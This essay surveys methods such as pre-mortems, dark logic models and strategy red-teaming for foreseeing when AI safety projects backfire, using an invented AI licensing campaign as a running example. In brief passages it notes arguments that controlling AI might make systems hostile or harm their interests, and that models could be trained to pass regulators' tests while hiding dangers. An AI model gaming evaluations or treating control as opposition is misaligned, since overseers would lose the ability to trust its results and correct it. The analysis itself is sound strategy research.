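# Structured methods for anticipating backfire in AI safety strategy

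## What backfire is and how it could be caught in advance

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions, or to detect when they do not. The work is also political, and includes campaigns for laws that would bind the companies building the most powerful systems. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work. But a project meant to reduce a danger can also increase it, and there are several methods for spotting such projects before anyone acts.

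An action backfires when it leaves its own goal worse off than if nobody had taken it. Let G₁ be the state of the goal after the action and G₀ the state it would have reached without the action. The net effect is G₁ − G₀, and the sign of the action is whether that difference is positive or negative. A plan that merely fails has a net effect of zero and wastes only its budget, while a plan that backfires also damages the goal. Sign uncertainty is real doubt about whether the net effect is positive or negative. It differs from doubt about size, since someone can be quite sure that a project will help and have no idea how much.

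Backfire has been measured in crime prevention. American programmes like Scared Straight took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. A systematic review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, covers nine studies from 1967 to 1992 with 946 participants. The reviewers pooled seven of the studies and found that the odds of later offending were 1.68 times as high among teenagers who had gone through a programme as among those who had not. If 40 in every 100 untreated teenagers went on to offend, that ratio would mean about 53 in every 100 treated ones.

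Public health researchers call backfire a paradoxical effect. In *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, Bavli (2023) distinguishes it from a harmful externality, which is damage to something the programme never aimed to change. A programme in England meant to reduce teenage pregnancy among 13- to 15-year-olds had a paradoxical effect, because evaluators found more pregnancies among the girls who took part than in the control group. A painkiller that works but raises the risk of heart attacks has a harmful externality. Bavli's concept of public health error is wider than either. It covers any choice with substantially worse consequences than an available alternative, including choices that did some good. By that standard, a foundation errs whenever it overlooks a much better grant, but its choice backfires only if it leaves things worse than not acting at all.

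The definition is hard to apply for two reasons. First, people have to state the goal before they can say whether an action damaged it. A law that keeps AI under human control but gives that control to a dictator has succeeded if the goal was human control, and may have backfired if the goal was a good future. Second, nobody can observe G₀. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and walks on, so the pedestrian gets worse care than if the student had stayed away. The student still seems to be helping, because observers can't see the call that would otherwise have been made.

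### Routes to backfire in AI safety

In June 2026 Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, gathered the routes he takes seriously, having found no good general list. Four of them bear most directly on decisions about what to fund:

- Faster AI progress: safety research can make AI systems more capable, and safety organisations bring talent, money and attention into AI, so that dangerous systems may arrive sooner.
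- Political polarisation: activism can turn people against the cause it serves.
- False reassurance: weak or misleading safety work can convince people that someone has the problem in hand.
- Concentration of power: measures that put AI under fewer hands raise the risk of authoritarian rule.

Schmied adds several others. For example, attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile, and the systems may have interests of their own that control would harm.

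Each item on the list is an argument that depends on a view of what would have happened otherwise. On faster progress, Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. Whether this was harmful on balance depends on G₀. In a forum discussion of Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), a philosophy article on charity that does harm, one reader replied that the same engineers might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture, but this cannot be tested.

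A less obvious form of false reassurance could come from solving real safety problems. The forum compilation *Quotes* includes an argument by the writer Wei Dai that company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an open problem with it. Solving the problems they can see therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems too obscure for them to notice. By this argument, even competent, honest safety research could do more harm than good. The argument assumes that visible problems do delay releases, and that there are obscure problems that more time would help solve.

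Concentration of power is the clearest case of sign uncertainty. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observes in the same compilation that a small number of AI companies could coordinate more easily and would be easier to regulate, which helps if the worry is a reckless race. It also leaves an enormously powerful technology with very few people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, points out that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Even if they agree on every effect of a policy that concentrates power, someone near the top of that range may accept the concentration for the sake of safety, while someone near the bottom will think the policy creates more risk than it removes.

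Schmied thinks it about 60% likely that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but says he has very little confidence in that figure. He opens his list with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, who puts the chance of doing good barely above 50%.

### Why small, young fields may be more exposed

The risk of backfire varies by field. According to 80,000 Hours, a failed novelist has at worst wasted some time, but a clumsy newcomer to what it calls a fragile field can set back everyone else in it. In such a field, it says, reputation and direction are unsettled, members cannot easily tell whether they are succeeding, experts disagree, and opponents are ready to use any mistake against the whole group. It considers global health relatively safe because the field is large, legitimate and often measurable, but says AI policy "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends.

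The charity's own history illustrates two of the mechanisms. In its early days it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the salary, partly because the idea brought easy publicity. It later issued several statements that most people should not do this, but the first impression stuck, and many people still think it is the charity's main advice. The charity also believes that by announcing research into careers it delayed anyone else in its community from starting a similar project. Both effects depend on a field being small, since a single announcement in a field as large as global health deters hardly anyone.

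Kokotajlo and Oprea turn the second mechanism into a general argument. When a group pursues a very valuable goal, there is some chance that it displaces a more competent person who would have achieved it. The loss is then as large as the success would have been. They conclude that the worst well-meant projects may do as much harm as the best do good, and that a class of projects can do net harm even if almost all of them do good. For example, ninety-nine projects worth +1 each and one worth −200 add up to −101. The argument shows that large backfires are possible but not how often they occur, and Kokotajlo and Oprea allow that the chance of displacing something better may be smaller than the chance of success.

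Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer gave a talk on the same problem in October 2018. The EA Forum's *Accidental harm* page lists it as further reading. Dalton offered a statistical reason to expect hidden effects to be negative. If a movement is doing unusually well, a random disturbance is more likely to pull it down towards the average than to push it further up. He said that a couple of days earlier he had seen no general reason to expect harm over benefit, and that conversations at the conference had changed his mind. His argument is weaker than it sounds for any particular plan, because a carefully designed campaign is not a random disturbance. They also named hidden benefits, such as the skills people gain from running a project and the lessons others can draw from it.

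All of this is argument and anecdote. Neither the article nor the talk compares how often projects backfire in young and old fields, which would be hard to do because young fields rarely measure their results. Criminologists could tell that Scared Straight backfired because they had comparison groups. A similar failure in AI policy could go unnoticed for years, so the lack of measured backfires there is weak evidence that the work is safe. 80,000 Hours also worries that its warnings will put people off valuable projects, and expects them to have the most effect on cautious people, who need them least.

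### A licensing campaign as an example

An invented case makes the methods easier to compare. A foundation is deciding whether to spend $10 million over four years campaigning for a national law that would license the largest AI models. Its goal is to lower the chance that a highly capable AI system causes a catastrophe. The alternative is that no campaign takes place and the foundation keeps the money.

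The foundation will have a theory of change, which is the chain of causes by which an action is supposed to produce its benefit. For this campaign it runs as follows:

1. The money pays for researchers, lawyers and campaigners, who draft a bill and win support for it.
2. The legislature passes the bill in something close to its original form.
3. The law requires developers to obtain a licence before they release any model above a certain size.
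4. A regulator tests each such model and refuses a licence to the dangerous ones.
5. Developers repair or withhold those models, and the chance of a catastrophe falls.

In addition to a sequence of steps like this one, the Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* calls for the mechanism behind each step and the assumptions and risks that determine whether it works. Here the second step assumes that industry lobbyists do not rewrite the bill before it passes, and the fourth assumes that the regulator has the skill to recognise a dangerous model. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) advises evaluators to consider possible harmful consequences alongside the intended ones.

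Some public health researchers also draw a second chain that ends in harm, called a dark logic model. One for the licensing law might start at step 4. The regulator cannot attract good engineers, its tests miss what matters, and it grants licences freely. Ministers and customers take a licence as proof of safety, so developers release models they would otherwise have held back for further checks. The law has passed and every earlier step has gone to plan, but the danger is greater than before. If the campaign had simply failed, it would have stopped at step 2, with $10 million spent and no law passed.

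This kind of drawing is rare in practice, at least in one neighbouring field. In *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025) report that only one of 35 accounts of quantitative studies of programmes teaching the public to think critically about health included any assessment of a possible adverse effect.

### Five methods, and what would count as evidence for them

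Five methods promise to bring the dark version of a plan to light. A pre-mortem begins with a plan and the team responsible for it. The team members assume that the plan has already failed and write down why, which yields a list of causes; in a backfire pre-mortem they assume that they carried the plan out and made the problem worse. Strategy red-teaming hands the plan's reasoning to outsiders with an assignment to find where it breaks, and they return a list of weak steps and doubtful assumptions. (The same word also describes attacks on an AI model to find its flaws, which is a separate activity.)

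Seeking out dissenters means consulting people who really hold the opposing view. Their disagreement is authentic dissent, unlike that of a devil's advocate, who argues an assigned view whether or not they believe it. The foundation hears their objections and learns how many informed people think the plan is harmful. That number matters because of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic of many possible actors to go ahead alone. For a written estimate, the planners use what they know to state a harm probability, the chance that the plan's net effect is negative. They can then compare it with the break-even harm probability, at which the plan's expected value is zero. A staged commitment divides the plan into steps and sets exit conditions in advance, which are observable results that would end or reverse the plan. The planners make a new decision at each step, so this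 method still works after funding begins.

It is much easier to show that such a method has some effect than to show that it prevents harm. An evidence ladder with four levels distinguishes between these two claims.

| Level | What people can show about the method | In the licensing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More or better concerns | Its users list more ways the plan could do harm, or more plausible ones | Staff think of the weak regulator, which they had missed |
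| 2. Lower confidence | Its users become less sure that the plan will work | Staff who were 90% sure of a benefit are now 70% sure |
| 3. Changed decisions | Its users drop, shrink or redesign the plan | The foundation pays for one year, or adds a budget for testing to the bill |
| 4. Better outcomes | Its users do less harm, or more good, than they would have done without it | The chance of a catastrophe ends up lower than if the foundation had skipped the exercise |

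A method can reach the first level without reaching the fourth. Oxman and colleagues did thorough work at the first level. Of the 70 experts they approached, 38 commented on a draft list of possible harms from a school programme in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, and the comments led to substantial revisions. In later interviews, three teachers, one from each country, mentioned no harms that were missing from the revised list. These findings are about the quality of the list, and data on pupils would be needed to show whether a better list prevents harm to them.

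The gaps between the levels are wide because people can list a concern and then ignore it. Vollmer admitted in the 2018 talk that he had asked for a lot of feedback on a project and then gone ahead with his original plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. A new decision can also be worse than the original. If the licensing law would have prevented a catastrophe, an exercise that led the foundation to drop it has itself backfired.

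Direct evidence at the fourth level would require many similar decisions, some made with the method and some without, and a way to measure how each turned out. Medicine and criminology can sometimes gather such evidence. It is harder to gather for AI safety strategy, because a country passes its first licensing law for AI models only once, and the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent may never happen, whether or not the law passes.

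## Pre-mortems: assuming the plan has already gone wrong

The pre-mortem became widely known in 2007, when the psychologist Gary Klein described it in a two-page article for managers. It takes a team half a day at most. Several groups of researchers have compared it with other ways of reviewing a plan, but they mostly counted the problems people listed or asked how confident people felt. These measures are on the two lowest levels of the evidence ladder. The studies also had people explain why a plan had failed, not how a plan that went ahead had done harm.

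### Klein's procedure

The exercise that Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out is for a team that has a plan and has not yet started on it. It has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally be too tactful to mention.
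4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded every reason.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy, worked out these steps in more detail. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) advises the facilitator to make the failure vivid: the project is far over budget, lawsuits are under way, and former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. The team writes in silence for up to 20 minutes, stopping when fewer than a fifth of them are still writing at once. The whole team then plans a response to each risk, and each member marks the three risks that worry them most. EFCOG also recommends inviting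 a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate decisions, add that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session.

Klein describes a project to supply advanced algorithms to military air-campaign planners. One team member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to it and the project succeeded. This is a changed decision, the third level of the ladder, though nobody can tell whether someone would have raised the problem later anyway.

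### Why it might work

One proposed reason is that a pre-mortem treats failure as certain. If a leader asks whether a plan might fail, people can decide that failure is unlikely and stop thinking about it. When the leader instead asks the team to assume that the plan has failed, they only have to discuss the cause.

The other proposed reason is that a pre-mortem gives people permission to voice doubts. Someone who criticises the plan in an ordinary meeting may look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem everyone's task is to find flaws. A devil's advocate has to argue the opposing case alone. Klein, quoted by the Process Excellence Network, says that a person who raises a problem in a pre-mortem is pulling in the same direction as everyone else. At a class in 2022 that McDermott (2023) attended, Klein demonstrated the need for this permission by showing participants the agenda and asking for questions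 or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

If the certainty frame explains most of the benefit of a pre-mortem, people should benefit from doing one alone. If permission matters more, the benefit should appear mainly in groups, especially those with a boss. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott) compared 43 students who did the exercise alone or in groups, and found no significant difference in how confident they were about the plan afterwards. This is only weak support for the certainty frame, because the sample was small and the plan was a response to a university email about changing a password, so nobody had much to fear from speaking up. Permission might matter much more to a programme officer whose director has spent a year promoting the licensing campaign.

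### Longer lists and better lists

The most quoted number about pre-mortems comes from an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. According to *The premortem*, a chapter that reviews the research, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

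Klein's article misstates this result. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the result was a longer list of reasons, not a more accurate one. The mistake has spread. EFCOG cites a gain of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks, and *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics help smokers quit, describes the effect as a gain in accuracy.

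EFCOG's own records come from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, where 39 pre-mortems identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Each session took about three hours. Some of the projects later compiled a formal register of risks, and 313 of the 425 risks in those registers (74%) came from the pre-mortem. The other 26% came from later reviews that went through the project one activity at a time. This comparison favors the pre-mortem, because it came first and the later reviews could only get credit for risks it had missed. EFCOG was also judging a practice that its own members used, and it did not record whether the projects turned out better.

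Gallop and colleagues ran a stronger test in 2016, which is also the subject of Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as a quality risk only if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had thought of the surprises that the real planners had missed. The pre-mortem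 teams did better on this measure too.

This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem produces better concerns, and the proposed changes come close to the third level. But the comparison was with brainstorming, which does not ask people to be pessimistic. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case exercise, which does. When 72 individuals evaluated a plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions. In a second experiment, with 82 people and a more complex plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The two methods led people to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so the wording of the question affects what people look for even when they find a similar number.

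A foundation could also ask an AI model to do the pre-mortem, but recent work gives some reason to distrust the resulting list. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would depend on. The forecasts covered 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and one of the 11 prompts for the Metaculus events was a pre-mortem. The researchers then had the models forecast each event many times and recorded the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. The predicted questions matched the recorded ones less often than they would have if the two lists had been shuffled at random. Missing information explains part of this for the Metaculus events, since the forecasts used web searches and the predictions did not. It cannot explain the basketball result, because there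 the model was given every report that the forecasts relied on. The experiment did not involve human teams, and a question on which a model's forecasts disagree may not be one that matters in the world. Still, having a model evaluate the plan many times and seeing where its answers differ would probably work better than asking it once for a list of risks.

### Lower confidence, and what people do next

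Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The five conditions included a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. The students then wrote down solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence rose again, most in the pre-mortem group.

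Confidence may have risen because the plan had improved, or because writing a remedy next to each problem is reassuring whether or not the remedy would work. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show which confidence level was most accurate. A foundation that wants to know how a pre-mortem affected its staff's confidence should ask them again at the end of the session, after they have written the remedies.

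Keysor and colleagues also found a drop in confidence. They had 53 students imagine that a plan had failed, imagine that it had succeeded, or do an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost the most confidence.

The largest set of studies casts doubt on whether lower confidence has any effect. *Problems with Premortems*, a research poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. The participants predicted the results of basketball play-offs (937 people) or fantasy football (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or tried to solve anagrams (85). Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. Participants also had a chance to improve their results,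 for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results, so the method reached only the second level of the ladder.

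These results deserve more weight than the others because the studies were large and preregistered and measured what people did. They are less informative about teams because the participants were individuals making predictions or pursuing personal goals, and nobody had to revise a plan afterwards, as the project manager does in Klein's procedure. Outside causes can also be the true ones. If the licensing bill fails because a recession takes over the legislature's agenda, the foundation is not to blame. The poster measured the share of outside causes, and people who list mostly outside causes have little to work with when they try to improve the plan.

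Evidence from teams is similar. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) found that teams designing video games listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate who supported the method, guessed that a pre-mortem generally won't cause anyone to abandon a plan but will probably lead to small improvements, according to a remark quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017). Koller and Lovallo say this is by design. The session comes after the decision to go ahead and is meant to reduce the risks, not reopen the decision, which makes it easier for people to be frank. That is reasonable if the plan is basically sound, but a plan that would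 do more harm than good may need to be dropped. A foundation worried about backfire should therefore hold the session before it commits the money.

One experiment did measure results. In *Premortem light*, about 50 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a shortened pre-mortem for half and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they made significantly fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer overall. This is evidence at the fourth level, but for a very different kind of task from AI safety strategy. A cadet's mistake shows up within minutes, and the same team can try both methods on the same afternoon. The errors were also failures of execution, and a plan can cause harm even when a team executes it perfectly.

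### The backfire pre-mortem

Oxman and colleagues cite a trial of Achievement for All, a British school improvement programme, which found negative effects on pupils' progress in reading. If the programme's designers had held an ordinary pre-mortem, they might have said that teachers had no time for the programme or that head teachers lost interest. Either would explain why the programme had no effect on reading, but not why it had a negative one.

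A reason for failure is usually a break in the theory of change, such as a lost vote, whereas a reason for backfire has to be something the plan adds to the world. The table applies both questions to the five steps of the invented licensing campaign.

| Step | Why did the campaign fail? | How did the campaign make a catastrophe more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff draft a bill and win support | The best campaigners leave | One political party adopts the cause and the other turns against it |
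| 2. The legislature passes the bill | Industry lobbyists defeat it | It passes in place of a stronger bill that another group was preparing |
| 3. Developers need a licence before release | A court strikes the law down | Developers keep their most capable models for internal use, where nobody else tests them |
| 4. A regulator tests the models | It never receives its budget | It approves dangerous models, and customers trust its approval |
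| 5. Developers repair or withhold dangerous models | They ignore the regulator | They train models to pass the tests, which hides the remaining dangers |

The two lists also require different responses. A team that fears failure will hire better campaigners and lobby harder. If the law would do harm, these efforts make things worse by raising the chance that it passes. An ordinary pre-mortem can therefore increase the damage from a plan that was going to backfire.

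A backfire pre-mortem keeps Klein's five steps but changes the announcement. For the licensing campaign, the leader might say, "It is 2032. We ran the campaign and the law passed. A catastrophe is now more likely than if we had done nothing. What did we do to cause this?" As each person reads out a reason, the leader asks whether the same thing would have happened without the campaign. If so, that reason goes on a separate list, because it isn't backfire. Asking what the group did may also help with the problem that Gandhi and colleagues found, since bad luck alone can't be the answer. People could still put most of the blame on others, for example by saying that lobbyists ruined the bill.

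The experiments on ordinary pre-mortems support the backfire version only indirectly. The comparisons with the worst-case exercise make it plausible that a different question would produce different answers, but they can't show that those answers would be right. People can also explain almost any outcome once they assume it has happened. A team could invent ten ways for a vaccination campaign to spread disease even if the campaign were an excellent idea. The number of stories therefore doesn't show whether the plan would do more harm than good, and someone still has to judge how likely each story is.

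The leader also has to word the goal carefully. Stratil (2024) describes how new wells in Bangladesh reduced deaths from diarrhoeal disease by replacing polluted surface water, but exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful levels of arsenic. If the leader had asked how the wells had made diarrhoea worse, nobody would have had reason to mention arsenic, but someone might have if the question had been about people's health.

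### Dark logic models

The dark logic models used in public health serve the same purpose but take longer to produce. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) advise evaluators to start with the intended chain of effects and question its assumptions. They recommend looking for chains that lead to harm by thinking about how people will respond to the rules and targets they face, comparing the programme with similar ones that worked or did harm, and consulting people who know local conditions.

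Bonell and colleagues tried this in retrospect on the English teenage pregnancy programme, where girls who took part reported nearly four times as many pregnancies as the comparison group, although the study was not randomised and lost touch with many participants. The government had set local providers targets for recruiting and keeping teenagers. Some providers met these by taking pupils whose schools required them to attend in place of normal lessons. These pupils may have felt that adults had labelled them as troublemakers, and behaved accordingly. Bonell and colleagues argue that evaluators could have foreseen this by talking early on to managers, who might have told them how anxious staff were about the targets.

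This procedure does more than a pre-mortem to connect a concern to its consequences. Someone in a pre-mortem just writes "recruitment targets", while someone building a dark logic model has to specify who responds to the targets, what they do, and why that leads to more pregnancies. An evaluator can then check each of those links. But Bonell and colleagues already knew how the programme had turned out, which makes it much easier to find a convincing chain.

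Cook, Hargreaves and colleagues (2018), in *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, drew up a dark logic model in advance for a programme to train volunteers in Greater Manchester to advise their neighbours about drinking and get involved in alcohol licensing decisions. Their grid sets five types of harm against the three ways of finding them. It includes the concerns that volunteers recovering from addiction might relapse and that local shopkeepers might react badly to people who intervened in licensing. Many entries concern harm to the volunteers or unfairness between communities, and few describe how drinking problems in the area could get worse.

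Cook and colleagues mention one such possibility elsewhere in the same plan, in their discussion of the statistics. If licences become harder to get in one area, new bars and shops may open just across the boundary. The researchers gave this as a reason not to use neighbouring areas as a comparison group. It would also harm the people living in those areas, so it belongs in the grid.

Dark logic models produce hypotheses, so they count as evidence at the first level of the ladder. Researchers use them mainly to decide what to measure. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)*, for example, used one to find gaps in the research on treating patients at home. A planner can use one earlier, to decide what to change in the plan. A backfire pre-mortem can quickly produce a list of ways the plan could backfire, and a smaller group can then spend a few days developing the most worrying ones into full causal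 chains.

### Three chains from the licensing campaign to harm

The backfire question produced an entry about models that developers keep for internal use. Written out in full, the chain is:

1. The law requires a licence before a company releases a model, but not before its own staff use it.
2. Getting a licence takes months, so companies release their models later. In the meantime they use the new models internally, including to write software and build the next model.
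3. Independent researchers get access later than they would have without the law, and so discover dangerous behaviour later.
4. A model causes a catastrophe from inside the company, before anyone outside has examined it.

The chain depends on two assumptions, that independent researchers find dangers the company misses (step 3) and that the law causes the delay. If companies would have kept their best models to themselves anyway, the law has done no harm by this route. The foundation could look for evidence on both points before it drafts the bill, and could ask for the licence to cover internal use.

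Another chain of events starts before the law exists. The campaign finds its legislative sponsors in the party that already favours regulation. The bill becomes identified with that party, so the other party attacks it and promises to repeal it. It passes by a few votes. After the next election, the new government repeals it and also closes a small public testing programme that both parties used to support. Developers now face less testing than if the campaign had never happened. This could only happen if there was cross-party support to lose, which the foundation can find out by asking legislators from both parties. It could also refuse to start until it has a sponsor from each.

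The third chain starts with the cost of a licence. Suppose testing and legal work are so expensive that only two companies can afford to apply, and hospitals, banks and the army come to depend on their models. When one of the models turns out to be dangerous, withdrawing it would cause immediate disruption and there is no competitor to switch to, so ministers press the regulator to leave it in use. Without the law there would have been several suppliers, and the government could have dropped the dangerous one. That last claim is the weak point in the story, because the cost of building large models might have reduced the market to two companies anyway. If so, making licences cheaper would not help much.

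These chains give the foundation facts to check and clauses to change, but none of them shows that the campaign is a bad idea. If a chain still looks plausible after that, the foundation needs an estimate of how likely it is.

### Pre-mortems in government

The foundation's list of ways its own bill could cause a catastrophe would be very useful to the bill's opponents. Jim Miller and Todd Rosenblum, two former Pentagon officials, faced the same problem with defence strategies. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts and strategies, and held pre-mortems in about two dozen reviews. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) say in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* that the team and the plans' sponsors learned something new every time. That is their own judgement, and it concerns the first level of the ladder.

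Miller and Rosenblum also describe three dangers of running a pre-mortem. Opponents inside the government may use the results to attack the plan, for example by telling the minister that a group found a dozen major flaws in an hour. Someone may tell the press or Congress about the results, or just that the exercise took place, undermining support for the plan. And participants may use the exercise, deliberately or not, to weaken or delay the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum point out that a plan with very little risk may also have very little benefit.

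Their remedy is to hold the pre-mortem quietly, in a trusted group, and to keep no written record. This protects the plan from leaks, but a trusted group is likely to be made up of people who already like the plan and may overlook its flaws. It also doesn't stop participants who want to weaken the plan unless the organiser excludes them, and they may have the most serious doubts.

Keeping no record also has drawbacks. Klein expects a pre-mortem to make a team more alert to early signs of trouble, which is harder when nobody can look up what the signs were. If staff leave during a four-year campaign, their replacements will not know what the original team was worried about. The organisation also cannot compare the predictions with what happened, so it cannot find out whether its pre-mortems are any good. EFCOG could count its 1,232 risks only because the project teams had written them down.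 A private foundation could compromise by keeping one dated copy that only a few people can open, though in many countries a government department might have to release even that under freedom of information law.

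## Red-teaming a strategy

The people in a pre-mortem usually wrote the plan, so an assumption they all share may never come up. Strategy red-teaming brings in outsiders who may question it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red team, which challenges the plan, from a red cell, whose members take the viewpoint of an adversary or another important party and work out what it would do. A review of the invented licensing campaign would need both.

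### From a list of assumptions to a changed plan

A red team starts by listing everything that has to be true for the plan to work. Some of these assumptions are in the theory of change, such as that the regulator can recognise a dangerous model. Others seem so obvious to the planners that nobody has written them down. Outsiders help find these because they have to ask about things the planners take for granted.

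The team then ranks the assumptions by how much the plan depends on each, for example by supposing that one is false and working out what would happen.

| Assumption | If it is false | Effect on the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not move their work abroad | They train their largest models in a country with weaker rules | It could do harm |
| Rival governments will not see the law as a chance to catch up | They speed up their own AI programmes | It could do harm |
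| No similar law would pass anyway | The campaign only brings the law forward by a year | It does less good |
| $10 million is enough | The campaign costs $14 million | It does less good per dollar |

The last two assumptions affect how much the strategy helps, but if either of the first two is wrong, the strategy could do harm instead. The red team should therefore spend most of its time on the first two, even if the planners are fairly sure of them.

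Attacking an assumption means looking for evidence that it is false. To find out whether developers would move abroad, the team could study what companies did when earlier laws raised their costs, and ask lawyers what a company would have to move to escape this one. Some members then form a red cell and play the developers, the bill's opponents and a foreign government, acting in each party's interests.

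Finally, the team reports to someone who can change the plan. The campaign manager is a poor choice, because a negative report threatens the manager's job. The UK Ministry of Defence names authority and consensus among the pressures that distort decisions, because people defer to those with power and, when unsure, copy those around them. A foundation could reduce both pressures by having the red team report to its board in writing before the director gives her opinion.

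The ministry's more formal techniques can take several hours, and it prefers to have a separate team run them. But it also says that red teams take time to assemble and that events often move too fast for this, so the third edition of its handbook concentrates on quick techniques that people can apply to their own work. This loses the outsider's view, which was the main reason to have a red team.

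The handbook's main example is the Iraq war. The Chilcot Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that the government had presented the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction with unjustified certainty and that its preparations for the war were wholly inadequate. The ministry sees a strong argument that red-teaming could have improved both the analysis and the outcome. Nobody can test this claim, and it assumes that ministers would have listened.

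### GiveWell's review of its top charities

The best record of red-teaming in practice comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs more than $300 million a year, mostly to health programmes in poor countries. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes how GiveWell examined the research behind its four top charities between August and November 2023. One provides malaria medicine, another mosquito nets and a third vitamin A supplements, while the fourth pays families to vaccinate their infants. Together they had received more than $1 billion on GiveWell's recommendation.

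About five researchers worked full-time for two weeks on each charity, or roughly 40 person-weeks in all. Most of them had little experience of the programmes they examined. Another five to seven colleagues who knew the research better answered their questions and assessed their arguments. Between one and four outside experts also commented on each charity. The team asked how GiveWell could be over- or underestimating each programme, and whether GiveWell would approach the programme differently if it were new to them.

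They found 14 problems. GiveWell classed four of them as mistakes that it should already have dealt with:

- It assumed that only about 5% of people would get mosquito nets from elsewhere if its campaigns did not exist. The figure came from trials about 30 years old.
- It took estimates of disease from a single source without checking them against others. In the Nigerian states where the vaccination charity works, that source's child death rates were negatively correlated with the United Nations' estimates, so a state that looked bad in one tended to look good in the other.
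- It overlooked overlaps between programmes. For example, vitamin A may save fewer lives among children who also receive the antibiotic azithromycin.
- It spoke too rarely to outside experts.

The other ten were weaker areas of the research, such as a cost-effectiveness model 225 lines long and outdated assumptions about how quickly mosquitoes become resistant to insecticide. GiveWell already knew about all ten and had put off addressing them, so for most of the list, the red team raised the priority of a known concern.

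Before following up on the problems its red teaming had identified, GiveWell predicted that they would lead it to add between $5 million and $40 million in grants in 2024 and drop an amount in the same range, out of a total of about $325 million. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that the exercise added about $37 million in grants and prevented about $20 million, out of about $340 million.

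Both results are within the predicted ranges, though a range whose top is eight times its bottom is easy to hit. GiveWell was also assessing its own work. For each changed grant, staff decided what share of the credit belonged to red-teaming, so a rejected $10 million grant counts as $7 million if they gave the exercise 70% of the credit. GiveWell accepts that some of these changes might have happened without red-teaming.

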